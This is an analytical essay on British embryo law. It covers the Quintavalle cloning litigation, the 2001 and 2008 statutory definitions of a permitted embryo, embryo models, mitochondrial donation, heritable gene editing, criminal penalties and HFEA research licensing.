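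Bingham thought cloned embryos easily met the test for being covered by the Act. They were very similar as organisms to embryos from IVF, so they belonged to the same genus. The main difference was that a cloned embryo might grow into a copy of somebody, and he took that as a reason to regulate it. Parliament had passed the Act to protect live human embryos outside the body, and the Act would fail to do so if scientists could avoid it by making embryos another way.

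The Law Lords held that "where fertilisation is complete" concerned when the Act protects an embryo, not how the embryo was made. Emily Jackson, a law lecturer at the London School of Economics, explained for PET that the definition of "embryo" contains the word "embryo", so the drafters must have relied on its ordinary meaning. On this view, the words that limit the definition are "live" and "human", which exclude dead and animal embryos. Jackson was also a member of the HFEA, whose powers were at stake, but her account of the reasoning is fair.

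The timing argument is not entirely convincing. The Act also covered eggs still in the process of fertilisation, so the phrase hardly affected when protection began, and the drafters could have left it out. But the argument is still more plausible than the alternative, that Parliament used those words to leave some human embryos without protection.

The Law Lords read section 3(3)(d) literally. It applied only to replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, and an unfertilised egg is not an embryo, so the HFEA could license nuclear transfer.

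### Whether the judges had legislated

Quintavalle called the decision "possibly one of the shoddiest legal judgements this country will ever read". In his article for the Progress Educational Trust, he attacked Bingham's premise that Parliament in 1990 did not know an embryo could exist without fertilisation. He wrote that cloning appeared in the Warnock report, the government's White Paper and the debates, and that the Alliance had given the judges kilos of written evidence about it. If Parliament knew about cloning, it must have deliberately defined embryos by fertilisation.

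He was partly right about the science. In 1986 the Danish embryologist Steen Willadsen, working in Cambridge, had reported cloning sheep by fusing cells from early embryos with unfertilised eggs whose nuclei he had removed. So by 1990 mammals had been born from unfertilised eggs, though nobody had yet done it with an adult's cell or with a human egg. But the wording of section 3(3)(d) suggests that Parliament had in mind a different procedure, which begins with an embryo. That embryo would already have been through fertilisation, so it would have met the definition before the procedure began. Members who pictured cloning in this way had no reason to think that section 1(1) left anything out.

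It is also hard to see how Parliament's knowledge would have helped him. He inferred that Parliament wanted to ban cloning, but his main argument in court left cloned embryos unregulated, which he did not believe Parliament wanted either.

The accusation that judges had done Parliament's job is more serious. Lord Phillips, as PET quoted him, came close to asking the question Wilberforce had forbidden. Jackson says judges may not ask what Parliament would have intended had it foreseen nuclear transfer, because they would be making law. Bingham avoided this by asking only whether Parliament could rationally have intended to leave cloned embryos out if it had known of them. The difference is small, since both judges imagined a better-informed Parliament. But Bingham's test is harder for a judge to abuse, because it requires that no sensible legislature could have wanted the other result. In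 this case, even the losing side did not defend that result on its merits.

*Cell phoney*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, observes that settling the legal question drew the courts into fundamental ethical dilemmas. That is true of the ruling's effects, because British scientists could now apply to clone human embryos. But both Houses had already voted for regulations that widened the purposes of embryo research, in debates that dealt at length with therapeutic cloning, so Quintavalle exaggerated when he wrote that the ruling bypassed the need for a parliamentary vote. The ruling did spare the government a full bill, which opponents could have amended.

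### The charge of inconsistency

The Law Lords read the definition of an embryo broadly and the ban in section 3(3)(d) strictly, and PET admitted that this seemed contradictory. If purpose matters more than wording, it should matter for both provisions. Reading both literally leaves cloned embryos unregulated, as Crane found, while reading both by their purpose might mean that cloning was banned, even for research. The HFEA could license cloning research only if judges used one approach for the definition and another for the ban.

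PET defended the outcome by arguing that Parliament wanted to prevent the birth of cloned babies but let scientists create embryos specifically for research, so it would probably have accepted cloned embryos. PET also cited the regulations on stem cell research, but members voted for those a decade after the Act, so they are poor evidence of what Parliament wanted in 1990. A bigger problem for PET's argument is that section 3(3)(d) applied to every licence, so even a research licence could not permit the one kind of cloning that Parliament clearly had in mind.

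A better defence is that the judges had more room to interpret one provision than the other. "Embryo" is a general word that in ordinary use covers a cloned embryo. "A cell of an embryo" does not ordinarily cover an unfertilised egg, and a judge who said it did would have been writing a new prohibition. This answers most of the charge, but the generous reading of "embryo" also widened the criminal law, making it a crime to clone an embryo without a licence. The Law Lords' reading of the definition was supported by the Act's purpose and was a tolerable reading of its words, while the words of section 3(3)(d) supported their reading but the purpose was doubtful.

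### Animal eggs and the definition of 2008

Within four years scientists proposed another kind of embryo that the Act did not clearly cover. In November 2006 teams at King's College London and Newcastle University applied to the HFEA for licences to put the nuclei of human body cells into animal eggs, because they could not get enough human eggs. Nearly all the DNA in the resulting embryo would be human, but a little mitochondrial DNA would come from the animal, so it was unclear whether the embryo was legally human.

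The HFEA looked to the Quintavalle judgment, in which Lord Millett described a human embryo as a live human organism with a full set of 46 chromosomes and "the normal potential to develop" into a foetus and eventually a person if placed in a woman. The *Select Committee on Science and Technology Fifth Report*, which MPs published in 2007, says that the HFEA appeared to draw from this a test of viability, under which the Act would not apply to a hybrid embryo if somebody could clearly prove that it could never be viable.

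The MPs had "grave scientific concerns" about this test. The only way to find out whether such an embryo would develop was to put it in a woman, which was illegal. An embryo that failed the test would also be completely unregulated, no matter how human its DNA was. Millett's description is also flawed because its chromosome count, taken literally, would exclude an embryo with Down's syndrome, which has 47 chromosomes, and he almost certainly did not intend this.

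In January 2007 the HFEA decided that the hybrids were probably within its powers, but it postponed considering the two applications until it had consulted the public. The MPs thought it should have considered them without delay. But the HFEA had been asking for clearer legislation since July 2002, when its chief executive called it "desperately needed", and its caution is understandable because people kept taking it to court.

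Parliament wrote the result of the Quintavalle case into statute through the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008, which replaced the definition of an embryo from 1 October 2009. In the amended *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, an embryo is "a live human embryo". References to an embryo also include an egg in the process of fertilisation or "undergoing any other process capable of resulting in an embryo", which covers nuclear transfer from the moment it begins. Hybrids became "human admixed embryos", a separate category with its own rules. Parliament also repealed section 3(3)(d), and the 14 days now run from the start of whatever process created the embryo.

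The new definition is hard to evade because it contains so little detail. Drafters who describe how people make embryos have to guess what scientists will invent. If they leave the method out, judges have to decide what counts as an embryo from the word's ordinary meaning.

Section 1(6) also lets the Secretary of State make regulations that extend the terms "embryo", "eggs", "sperm" or "gametes" to further things, if that seems necessary or desirable in the light of developments in science or medicine. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but the government does not need a new Act. Ministers can only add to the definitions, not remove anything from them, and section 1(7) prevents them from adding anything that contains animal nuclear or mitochondrial DNA.

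This power may make judges less willing to repeat what they did in 2003. In the 2011 case the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, a charity that provides abortions, wanted women to be allowed to take the second of two abortion drugs at home. The law required "any treatment for the termination of pregnancy" to take place in a hospital or an approved place. The charity relied on Quintavalle to argue that, given modern medicine, "treatment" could end when the doctor prescribed the drug. The High Court refused, partly because Parliament had already empowered the Secretary of State to approve other places, potentially including the home, and so to respond to changes in medicine. Someone who asks a court to stretch "embryo" today can expect the government to make a similar argument from section 1(6).

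### Embryo models

Scientists grow embryo models from stem cells, without fertilisation or nuclear transfer, to imitate early embryos. Some have had a heartbeat and traces of blood, according to a law reform essay from the Bar Council, which represents barristers. Scientists hope to use the models to study miscarriage, infertility and the safety of medicines in pregnancy.

In 2024 the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, stated its position that embryo models are not human embryos in current law. The same HFEA statement says UK law does not allow anyone to use them in treating patients. The Bar Council essay says embryo models fall outside the Act because they differ physically from embryos and cannot develop into a human being.

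Both reasons concern what today's models are like, and scientists are trying to make the models more realistic. After Quintavalle, coming from stem cells does not by itself exclude a model from being an embryo, because the manner of creation does not matter. If a model became similar enough to an IVF embryo, Bingham's reasoning would make it an embryo in law, and the words "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo" would cover the steps that led up to it. But nobody could be sure when that had happened, because the obvious evidence would be whether the model could grow into a baby, and nobody can ethically test that. MPs made the same complaint about hybrids in 2007.

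The ban on transfer to a womb may also have a gap, because it applies to embryos and does not obviously cover a model that is not an embryo. The gap is smaller than the one in 2001, since there would be a strong case that a model that could become a child is an embryo. The gap would mainly protect someone who attempted a pregnancy that was bound to fail, although the attempt could still injure the woman.

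In July 2024 PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a research network at the University of Cambridge, published a voluntary code of practice for this work. It rules out transferring a model to a human or animal womb but sets no equivalent of the 14-day limit. PET's *First dedicated guidance for embryo model research published by experts* explains that different models grow at different speeds and can skip stages, so a fixed number of days would not mean much. Limits are to be set case by case. Roger Sturmey, who chaired the group that drafted the code, said that a proposal to grow something closely resembling an embryo older than 14 days would have to be "very well justified".

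Others want firm limits. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (*Cell*, January 2026) starts from the principle that no model should ever become capable of sentience, such as feeling pain. Ordinary oversight would apply until a model reached roughly the stage of a 28-day embryo. Scientists would recognise that stage by physical signs such as the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. With stricter oversight, they could continue to the equivalent of day 56. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) introduces another ethical framework, from Naomi Moris and colleagues.

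An advantage of limits based on sentience is that scientists need not decide whether an embryo model is really an embryo, but a British court might still have to. If it found that a model at the 28-day stage was a live human embryo, whoever had grown it would have committed a crime by keeping it past the 14-day legal limit.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on ethics in biology and medicine, wants Parliament to remove that risk. In a 2026 briefing, it repeated the conclusion of its 2024 report that regulating models as embryos would be disproportionate, and warned that a similar legal interpretation had effectively halted the research in Australia. It recommends amending the 1990 Act to state that models and embryos are distinct, prohibit anyone from implanting a model in a person or an animal for reproduction, and set up a "regulatory sandbox", in which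 a regulator can test rules on a small scale.

The council's proposals need a new Act of Parliament, because ministers could not carry them out under section 1(6). That power would let ministers declare embryo models to be embryos, but this would apply the 14-day limit and the rest of the Act to them at once, which is the opposite of what the council wants.

The government has shown little urgency. In July 2025 a health minister, Baroness Merron, told the Lords that the government had made no formal assessment of how to regulate embryo models, whether by secondary legislation, a code of practice or the HFEA. It was considering the HFEA's November 2023 proposals for changing the law and would decide how to proceed "at the earliest opportunity" (Merron (2025), in *Human Embryo Experiments*). Until Parliament acts, scientists who work on embryo models are relying on the HFEA's interpretation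 of "embryo", which does not bind a court.

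## The ban on placing a cloned embryo in a woman, and its one exception

Until the High Court's ruling of 15 November 2001, the HFEA had kept reproductive cloning out of Britain by saying it would not license it. The ruling put cloned embryos outside the HFEA's authority, so that policy no longer had any effect. An Italian doctor was saying publicly that he would clone a child, and ministers decided to act without waiting for their appeal.

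The government introduced a bill on 21 November 2001. The Lords took it through every stage on 26 November, eleven days after the ruling, and the Commons did the same on 29 November. It received royal assent on 4 December, according to the Department of Health's notes on the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*. The Act created one offence, placing in a woman a human embryo created "otherwise than by fertilisation". The maximum sentence was ten years in prison, a fine, or both.

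### One question about every embryo

Hazel Blears, the health minister who took the bill through the Commons, said that any list of banned procedures would almost certainly be out of date within months, according to Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*. The Act therefore banned placing in a woman any embryo created other than by fertilisation. Clinics could still place embryos created by fertilisation if they had a licence from the HFEA. The ban covered nuclear transfer and parthenogenesis, in which an egg starts to develop without a sperm, and would also cover any future method that did not use fertilisation.

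The drawback was that the crime depended entirely on the word "fertilisation", which the Act did not define. Lord Brennan, a former chairman of the Bar, asked the Lords to imagine a jury wanting to know what the word meant before convicting somebody of a crime with a ten-year sentence. He proposed defining it as the fertilisation of a human egg by a single human sperm. Lord Winston replied that two sperm sometimes enter the same egg, and that a scientist might be able to remove the extra chromosomes. He added that every biologist would define fertilisation differently, because the process takes about a day (Hansard). Lord Hunt, the minister, thought a more precise definition would exclude more, and Brennan withdrew the amendment.

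Brennan was right that criminal courts read an ambiguous offence in the defendant's favour. But a clone made by nuclear transfer is an easy case because it involves no sperm, and no biologist's definition would have helped the person who made it.

### What the 2001 Act left out

Baroness Walmsley, a Liberal Democrat, complained that the bill gave cloned embryos only one of the four protections that fertilised embryos had (Hansard). It kept them out of women, but it did not stop anybody from putting them in animals, exporting them or experimenting on them after 14 days. Other members found further gaps, and ministers conceded most of them:

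- Several peers asked about gestating a cloned embryo in an animal. Hunt understood that no researchers had suggested cloning a person this way, or that it would work, and said the government would return to the matter after its appeal.
- Simon Thomas, a Welsh MP, asked about growing a clone outside the body or in a man, and Andrew Lansley, a Conservative, asked about artificial wombs. Blears said that the government would have to consider these possibilities if it lost the appeal.
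- On export, Blears admitted that nothing prevented someone from creating a cloned embryo in Britain and sending it abroad for a woman's treatment. She knew of nobody who wanted to do this, and hoped that the HFEA would take it into account when it licensed clinics.
- Brennan wanted to treat anyone who created or kept a cloned embryo without an HFEA licence as intending to commit the new crime. Hunt objected that this would catch scientists who had no such intention. After the High Court's ruling the HFEA could not license work on cloned embryos, so the amendment would in practice have stopped the research altogether.
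- Baroness Blatch, another Conservative, pointed out that the High Court had doubted whether a clone was an embryo before its first division, so a doctor might lawfully transfer one at the one-cell stage. Hunt answered that the government considered a one-cell embryo to be an embryo.

Peers put down nine amendments but either withdrew or did not move each one. Hunt accepted that the bill was a stopgap, and in most of their answers he and Blears in effect asked Parliament to wait for the Court of Appeal. This was risky, but the government won on 18 January 2002, when the court ruled that the 1990 Act did cover cloned embryos. That Act already made it a crime to put a human embryo in an animal. Its 14-day limit on keeping embryos also ruled out using an artificial womb, which would have had to keep the embryo alive for much longer. Export again needed the HFEA's permission, which Hunt had said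 it would give only where the intended use would be legal in the UK. The worst gaps had stayed open for about six weeks after the bill became law. If the government had lost, they would have stayed open until it got another bill through Parliament.

Lansley also asked why the government needed a separate statute instead of adding cloned embryos to the prohibitions in section 3(2) of the 1990 Act. David Cameron, then a new MP, asked much the same thing. Blears replied that adding them might require extensive amendments, and that she was dealing with an emergency.

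### The list of what is allowed

Parliament did eventually amend section 3(2). In 2005 the Commons Science and Technology Committee advised it to stop trying to define embryos and instead to specify which ones could go into a womb. The government saw merit in this and promised to consult on it, according to its reply to the committee, *Human Reproductive Technologies and the Law* (2005). The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* then repealed the 2001 Act and put a new rule into the 1990 Act. Section 3(2) now says that nobody may place in a woman any embryo other than a "permitted embryo", or any eggs or sperm other than permitted ones. Section 3ZA sets out the conditions:

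- A permitted egg is one "produced by or extracted from the ovaries of a woman", with unaltered nuclear and mitochondrial DNA.
- Permitted sperm come from the testes of a man, and their DNA must also be unaltered.
- A permitted embryo comes from the fertilisation of a permitted egg by permitted sperm. The DNA in all its cells must be unaltered, and it may contain no cells except those that arose when its own cells divided.

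The ban in the 2001 Act depended only on how an embryo was created. Section 3ZA also sets conditions on where the egg and sperm came from and what has happened to the embryo since. A new technique that does not meet every condition is forbidden automatically, even if Parliament has never considered it. The old section 3(3)(d) banned one named technique, so it did not cover new ones unless Parliament amended it.

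This approach also forbids harmless or useful new techniques until somebody persuades Parliament to allow them. The committee would probably have disliked that, because it thought critics should have to demonstrate harm before the law held up progress in reproductive medicine. The government disagreed because some harms to future children cannot be demonstrated in advance. The government's view seems right for a procedure whose first real test is a birth, though such a ban can keep a good treatment from patients for years.

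The section does not define "altered". Every child is born with dozens of mutations that neither parent had, so on the most literal reading hardly any embryo would qualify. A court would almost certainly take the word to mean a change that somebody made.

The definitions of "woman" and "man" include girls and boys "from birth", so if doctors freeze some of a girl's ovarian tissue before cancer treatment, eggs from that tissue can still be permitted eggs years later. Eggs from an aborted foetus cannot be permitted eggs, and Parliament had already banned their use in fertility treatment in 1994, after a campaign by Baroness Knight.

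### Seven embryos

The table applies the test to seven kinds of embryo.

| Embryo | May a clinic place it in a woman? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IVF embryo | Yes, with a licence | It meets every condition |
| Clone made by nuclear transfer | No | No sperm fertilised the egg |
| Half of a split embryo | The statute is unclear | Whether fertilisation "created" it |
| Gene-edited embryo | No | Its DNA has been altered |
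| Embryo from laboratory-grown eggs or sperm | No | They did not come from ovaries or testes |
| Embryo from an egg given a skin cell's nucleus | Almost certainly not | The egg's nuclear DNA has been replaced |
| Embryo after mitochondrial donation | Only if the HFEA approves the individual case | The exception in section 3ZA(5) |

An ordinary IVF embryo is still permitted after a clinic removes a few of its cells to test for an inherited disease, because the section forbids adding cells but not removing them. The clone fails the first condition for a permitted embryo. It would probably fail the egg condition too, because the scientist has removed the egg's own nuclear DNA. The government's notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* confirm that the section is meant to prevent reproductive cloning and replace the 2001 Act.

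The split embryo is the hardest case. Suppose an embryologist separates a four-cell IVF embryo into two pairs of cells, and each pair grows into an embryo. The original egg and sperm were both permitted, and nobody has altered any DNA or added any cells. The remaining question is whether each new embryo "has been created by the fertilisation" of that egg or by the splitting.

Both readings are possible. In 2001 Hunt assumed that embryos made by splitting a fertilised embryo stayed within the rules for fertilised embryos, and relied on the HFEA's policy of not licensing splitting for treatment. If splitting counted as a separate kind of creation, a clinic would also have to discard an IVF embryo that split into twins by chance in the dish, and it is hard to believe that Parliament wanted that. But someone who deliberately splits an embryo is making a genetic copy, which is close to what the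 ban is meant to prevent.

Singapore's cloning statute, published on Singapore Statutes Online, resolves this difficulty by providing that an embryo made by splitting does not count as created by fertilisation. British law has no such provision. Since courts interpret ambiguous offences in the defendant's favour, a prosecutor would struggle to convict a doctor under section 3(2) for transferring a split embryo. The doctor would have a weaker defence for splitting the embryo without a licence, because splitting probably counts as bringing about the creation of an embryo, which requires one. Parliament has never plainly forbidden this kind of cloning, so the clear obstacle to it is still, as in 2001, the licensing system and the HFEA's policy.

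Section 3ZA rules out using laboratory-grown eggs or sperm to start a pregnancy because of where they came from, even if they are indistinguishable from natural ones. Scientists have turned mouse skin cells into stem cells, turned those into eggs, and bred healthy mice from the eggs. The same technique in humans could let people who have no eggs or sperm of their own have genetic children. An immature egg that a doctor removes from an ovary and ripens in a dish can still be permitted, because the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* counts cells of the female germ line as eggs "at any stage of maturity".

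People who support the present law can still find this test awkward. Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, said at the trust's debate on permitted embryos that UK fertility law gives confidence while science changes, but that the 2008 definition does not fully match the science, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Fertility Frontiers*. The ovary rule is an example of that mismatch. It made sense as a safety rule when eggs could come only from ovaries, but it bars laboratory-grown eggs however strong the evidence that they are safe.

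### An egg with a skin cell's nucleus

In September 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University reported a method that combines cloning with fertilisation. The researchers put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated egg by nuclear transfer, induced the egg to discard about half of the 46 chromosomes, and fertilised it with sperm. They made 82 of these eggs, and about 9 per cent of those fertilised reached the blastocyst stage. The embryos had abnormal chromosomes, partly because the eggs discarded chromosomes at random instead of losing one from each pair.

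A child born this way would not be a clone, as half of the nuclear DNA would come from the sperm. The embryo comes from fertilisation, so the 2001 Act would not have made it a crime to place it in a woman. Section 3ZA is stricter, but whether it prohibits this is arguable. The egg did come from a woman's ovaries, and a defence lawyer could say that the scientists replaced the egg's DNA without altering it, since they did not rewrite any genes.

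The exception for mitochondrial donation is good evidence that replacing an egg's nuclear DNA counts as altering it. That treatment can also involve replacing the nuclear DNA of a donor's egg, and Parliament thought it needed a special power to make the result a permitted egg. There would have been much less need for that power if the replacement did not count as an alteration. So the Oregon egg is almost certainly not a permitted egg. Ministers could not use the power to approve it, because the method treats infertility and does not prevent mitochondrial disease.

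### The same words ban heritable gene editing

Parliament passed section 3ZA in 2008, four years before scientists showed how to use CRISPR, the tool that made gene editing cheap and fairly precise. The section still forbids all the obvious ways of using CRISPR to produce a child. If a scientist edits an egg or sperm, neither it nor any embryo made from it is permitted. If a scientist edits an embryo, that embryo is not permitted because its DNA has been altered. A doctor cannot avoid the rule by inseminating a woman with edited sperm, because section 3(2) covers eggs and sperm as well as embryos.

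The law is less clear about a man who conceives a child through sex after doctors have edited the sperm-producing cells inside his body, because it would be strange to describe that as placing sperm in a woman. Medicines regulators would have to approve the treatment first, so the gap is probably not large.

The ban applies whatever the purpose of the edit. If both parents have cystic fibrosis, all their embryos will inherit it, so the parents cannot use testing to choose a healthy one. Editing might one day help, but placing the edited embryo in the mother would carry the same maximum sentence as placing a clone. Ministers can make an exception only for mitochondrial disease, so even a government that wanted to allow a single edit for a single fatal illness would need a new Act.

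A second prohibition prevents a treatment licence from authorising anyone to alter the DNA of a cell while it is part of an embryo, except under the rules on mitochondrial donation. The 1990 Act originally prohibited altering the genetic structure of an embryo's cells in research too, unless regulations allowed it, and no government ever made such regulations. The 2008 Act removed the research prohibition, so the HFEA could license scientists to edit embryos in the laboratory, although the same Act prohibited placing edited embryos in a woman. Britain had already adopted this division between research and treatment for cloned embryos.

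### How Parliament made the exception

Section 3ZA(5) lets ministers make regulations under which an egg or embryo can be permitted even if it has undergone a process "designed to prevent the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease". When Parliament granted this power, nobody could offer the treatment. The government promised during the debates not to use the power until it considered a technique safe and effective.

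According to the Department of Health's *Memorandum to the Health Committee* (2014), researchers asked the government in 2010 to make the regulations. The HFEA convened an expert panel, which found two techniques promising but wanted more evidence of safety. While scientists did further experiments, the HFEA ran workshops, focus groups and an online questionnaire. In March 2013 it reported that, on balance, participants favoured allowing the treatment under careful control, though some people opposed it. The panel had still found no evidence that either technique was unsafe, but it asked for more experiments. Ministers published draft regulations for consultation in February 2014.

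Both Houses had to approve the final version of the regulations, and neither could amend it. The Commons approved it by 382 to 128 on 3 February 2015, and the Lords by 280 to 48 three weeks later. The regulations came into force that October, and the UK became the first country to pass a law specifically allowing mitochondrial donation.

They cover two techniques. In maternal spindle transfer, an embryologist removes the chromosomes from a donor's egg, replaces them with the chromosomes from the mother's egg, and then fertilises it. In pronuclear transfer, the embryologist fertilises both eggs first. For a few hours, the DNA from the egg and the sperm sits in separate packets called pronuclei. The embryologist moves both pronuclei from the mother's fertilised egg into the donor's, after discarding the pronuclei already there. This procedure uses two fertilised eggs to produce at most one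 embryo, which is a serious objection for anyone who thinks an embryo has a person's rights from fertilisation.

The regulations keep most of the ordinary test. In the copy hosted by BioDiritto, an Italian website on biology and law, pronuclear transfer requires that both starting embryos meet the usual definition of a permitted embryo and that their eggs come from different women. An embryo that qualifies only through the regulations cannot be a starting embryo, so a clinic cannot repeat the procedure on an embryo the procedure produced. After the transfer, nobody may alter the new embryo's DNA or add cells to it. These conditions also exclude clones, because the nuclear DNA that goes into the donor's egg must have come from an egg and a sperm.

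### Licences for individual patients

A clinic needs specific permission to offer the treatment, and the HFEA must then approve each patient. It must find a particular risk that the woman's eggs carry faulty mitochondrial DNA, and a significant risk that a child with the fault would develop serious disease. In December 2016 the HFEA decided to allow cautious use of the techniques for women who were unlikely to have a healthy child through embryo testing. It licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017, and by July 2025 it had approved 35 patients.

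That month the Newcastle team reported its first results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Seven of the 22 women who had begun treatment by pronuclear transfer had given birth to a total of eight children, four girls and four boys, including a pair of identical twins. An eighth woman was still pregnant. All the children were healthy at birth and were developing normally.

The treatment reduces the risk of disease but does not remove it, because the embryologist moves a few of the mother's mitochondria along with the pronuclei. Blood tests at birth found none of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA in five of the children. In the other three, it made up about 5, 12 and 16 per cent of their mitochondrial DNA. Symptoms usually appear only at much higher levels, often around 80 per cent, so these children will probably stay well.

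But the share of the mother's mitochondrial DNA can change as cells divide, and may differ between the blood and organs that doctors cannot easily test. In a Greek trial of spindle transfer for infertility, six children were born, and in one of them between 30 and 60 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA came from the mother, up from under 1 per cent in the embryo. That mother did not have mitochondrial disease, so the child was not at risk from it. A similar increase in a Newcastle patient's child could cause illness. Eight young children are too few to show how often this happens, and the Newcastle team is following them as they grow.

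### Whether it was a first step towards engineering children

Opponents argued in 2015 that if Parliament allowed mitochondrial donation, it would find it hard to set a new limit on inherited genetic changes. Human Genetics Alert and the Center for Genetics and Society, an American campaign group, had long warned that the treatment would make other such changes easier to justify. If a country allows a germline change to prevent one serious disease, it has to explain why it forbids one that would prevent another. Opponents also said that women at risk could already have healthy children by using donor eggs. Unlike donor eggs, the treatment gives the mother a genetic link to her child.

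The government tried to avoid part of this argument through its choice of words. In 2014 it accepted that mitochondrial donation changes the germline, because girls born from it will pass the donor's mitochondria to their children. But it said this was not "genetic modification", a term it reserved for changes to nuclear DNA. The distinction has some substance. Mitochondrial DNA contains 37 genes, compared with about 20,000 in the nucleus, and doctors replace a faulty set with a healthy one from another woman, without writing new sequences or choosing a child's traits. Still, the procedure changes the DNA that descendants will inherit, and the government would have done better to say so plainly and defend it.

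The statute gave supporters a stronger reply, because the power in section 3ZA(5) extends only to processes that prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Using that power did not loosen the ban on editing nuclear DNA, and a minister who wants to allow such editing still needs an Act of Parliament, as in 2014. More than a decade after the vote, Britain has not legalised heritable editing or reproductive cloning. The slippery slope argument was therefore mistaken in its legal form, which held that one permission would automatically widen into another.

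The political form of the objection is harder to dismiss. Parliament created the power when the treatment was still hypothetical, and when members later voted on using it, they could only accept or reject the regulations as a whole. A future government could ask for a similar power over gene editing and cite the children in Newcastle as evidence that the first exception went well. Whether that would be bad depends on what one thinks of the edit. The critics were right that the 2015 vote gave up the principle that Britain never allows an inherited genetic change, but they have not shown that the limit Parliament set in its place is too weak to last.

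### Penalties and prosecutors

Placing a forbidden embryo in a woman still carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, a fine, or both, under section 41 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. The maximum is the same for placing forbidden eggs or sperm, or a human admixed embryo, in a woman.

The Act has a defence for honest mistakes, but only for people who work within the licensing system. An embryologist in a licensed clinic who is deceived about where an embryo came from can escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps, and exercised all due diligence, to avoid the offence.

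The offence targets whoever places the embryo, but the ordinary criminal law also covers people who knowingly help. Hunt told the Lords in 2001 that this could include the woman herself, if she took part actively and knowingly. Lord Alton worried that a woman desperate enough for a child to agree to the procedure might then change her mind, and that the threat of prison would keep her from seeking proper medical care. Hunt replied that prosecutors would consider the circumstances, and that he understood nobody had prosecuted a woman under the 1990 Act. A woman in that position would therefore have to rely on prosecutors' discretion, and section 41 gives her no firmer protection.

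Alton also asked how inspectors would tell a cloned embryo from a fertilised one, and did not get a proper answer. Winston said that once a baby was born, everyone would know. A DNA test would reveal a clone if investigators had a sample from the person who was cloned. By then the law could only punish those responsible, so the ban works mainly by deterring people and making licensed clinics unwilling to help.

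A prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions in England and Wales, or of the Director of Public Prosecutions for Northern Ireland there. Private citizens and campaign groups can start many kinds of criminal case in England, but the consent rule stops them from prosecuting a fertility clinic on their own. Scotland has no equivalent clause because the Lord Advocate already controls prosecutions there. A private individual would have to ask the High Court of Justiciary for permission, which Blears told MPs was extraordinarily rare.

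## How research on cloned embryos is licensed

The HFEA granted its first licence to create cloned embryos in August 2004, to a team in Newcastle. Before that, ministers had to widen the purposes for which the HFEA could license embryo research, and the courts had to rule that a cloned embryo was legally an embryo.

### Which research the law allows

As first passed, the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* let the HFEA license embryo research for five purposes. Four concerned reproduction: treating infertility, understanding miscarriage, improving contraception, and detecting genetic faults in embryos before implantation. The fifth was understanding the causes of congenital disease (disease present from birth). None of these purposes covered cloning embryos to grow nerve cells for patients with Parkinson's disease.

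Ministers could add purposes by regulation, if the research would increase knowledge about disease or about how embryos form and develop, or would help people apply that knowledge. In August 2000 an expert group under the Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, recommended using this power for stem cell research, including research on cloned embryos. The Commons agreed that December by 366 votes to 174 and the Lords the following month. *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001* came into force on 31 January 2001 and added three purposes:

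- increasing knowledge about the development of embryos
- increasing knowledge about serious disease
- enabling scientists to apply such knowledge in developing treatments for serious disease.

The regulations take up less than a page and mention neither cloning nor stem cells. They made it possible to license therapeutic cloning solely by changing the purposes for which scientists could use embryos.

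In 2008 Parliament merged the old and new purposes into a single list of eight and widened it slightly. According to the government's notes to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*, the list now covers serious medical conditions as well as diseases, because damage to nerves or other tissue from an injury is not a disease. The HFEA can also license basic research if it thinks the knowledge might be useful against such conditions.

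The last purpose on the list is still "increasing knowledge about the development of embryos". It is hard to think of a serious experiment on a human embryo that would not do this. The list would stop a company from testing cosmetics on embryos, but it has excluded very little real science since 2001, so most limits on research have to come from other parts of the licensing process.

### An application under today's rules

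The HFEA can license a team to clone embryos from patients with motor neurone disease, extract stem cells, and study what goes wrong as those cells turn into nerves. It gave the Roslin Institute, where Dolly the sheep was born, a licence for roughly this project in February 2005. Increasing knowledge about serious disease is one of the purposes for which the law allows such research. The HFEA must also consider the work "necessary or desirable" for that purpose, which is not difficult to show, since research can be desirable even if there are other ways to learn the same thing.

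The HFEA must then be satisfied that using embryos is necessary for the research. This rule dates from 1990, and the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* kept it. The team would have to explain why it could not use mice, or stem cells made without embryos. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), researchers who want to create embryos, rather than use those left over from IVF, must also show an exceptional need that leftover embryos cannot meet.

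A cloning team could easily meet that last requirement, because no leftover embryo has a particular patient's genes. It would find it much harder now than in 2005 to show that it needed embryos at all, although Parliament has not changed the wording of the necessity test. In 2005 cloning looked like the only way to get stem cells that matched a living patient, but since 2007 scientists have been able to make such cells from skin.

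Opponents of embryo research think such tests do little to protect embryos. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *A briefing on the HFEA consultation* criticises a "noticeable gap" between the rhetoric of respect for the embryo and the practice of facilitating experiments. The centre opposes all destructive research, but it has a point about the tests, since neither requires the HFEA to decide whether particular knowledge is worth destroying embryos for. Parliament decided that question in general terms when it approved the research purposes.

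The HFEA sends the proposal to outside experts for review, and the research team also needs approval from a research ethics committee. Inspectors visit the laboratory, and then a licence committee decides whether to grant the licence. A research licence lasts for three years at most, so a longer project must repeat much of this process.

### Consent from everyone whose cells are used

Making a cloned embryo takes an egg from one person and a body cell from another, and both people must consent. The HFEA's *Standard Licence Conditions* (2022) set out what the research team must tell these donors beforehand. The team must describe the project, how it is funded and how the researchers or their departments will benefit. It must also say that refusing will not affect the donors' treatment, and that they can withdraw until the team uses the embryo.

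If the team plans to extract stem cells, donors also need to know that the cells may go on dividing indefinitely and that other laboratories, including foreign ones, may use them for quite different research. Donors also need to know that somebody may patent the cells or make money from them, that donors will receive none of that money, and that they will have no say over what happens to the cells once the team has used the embryo.

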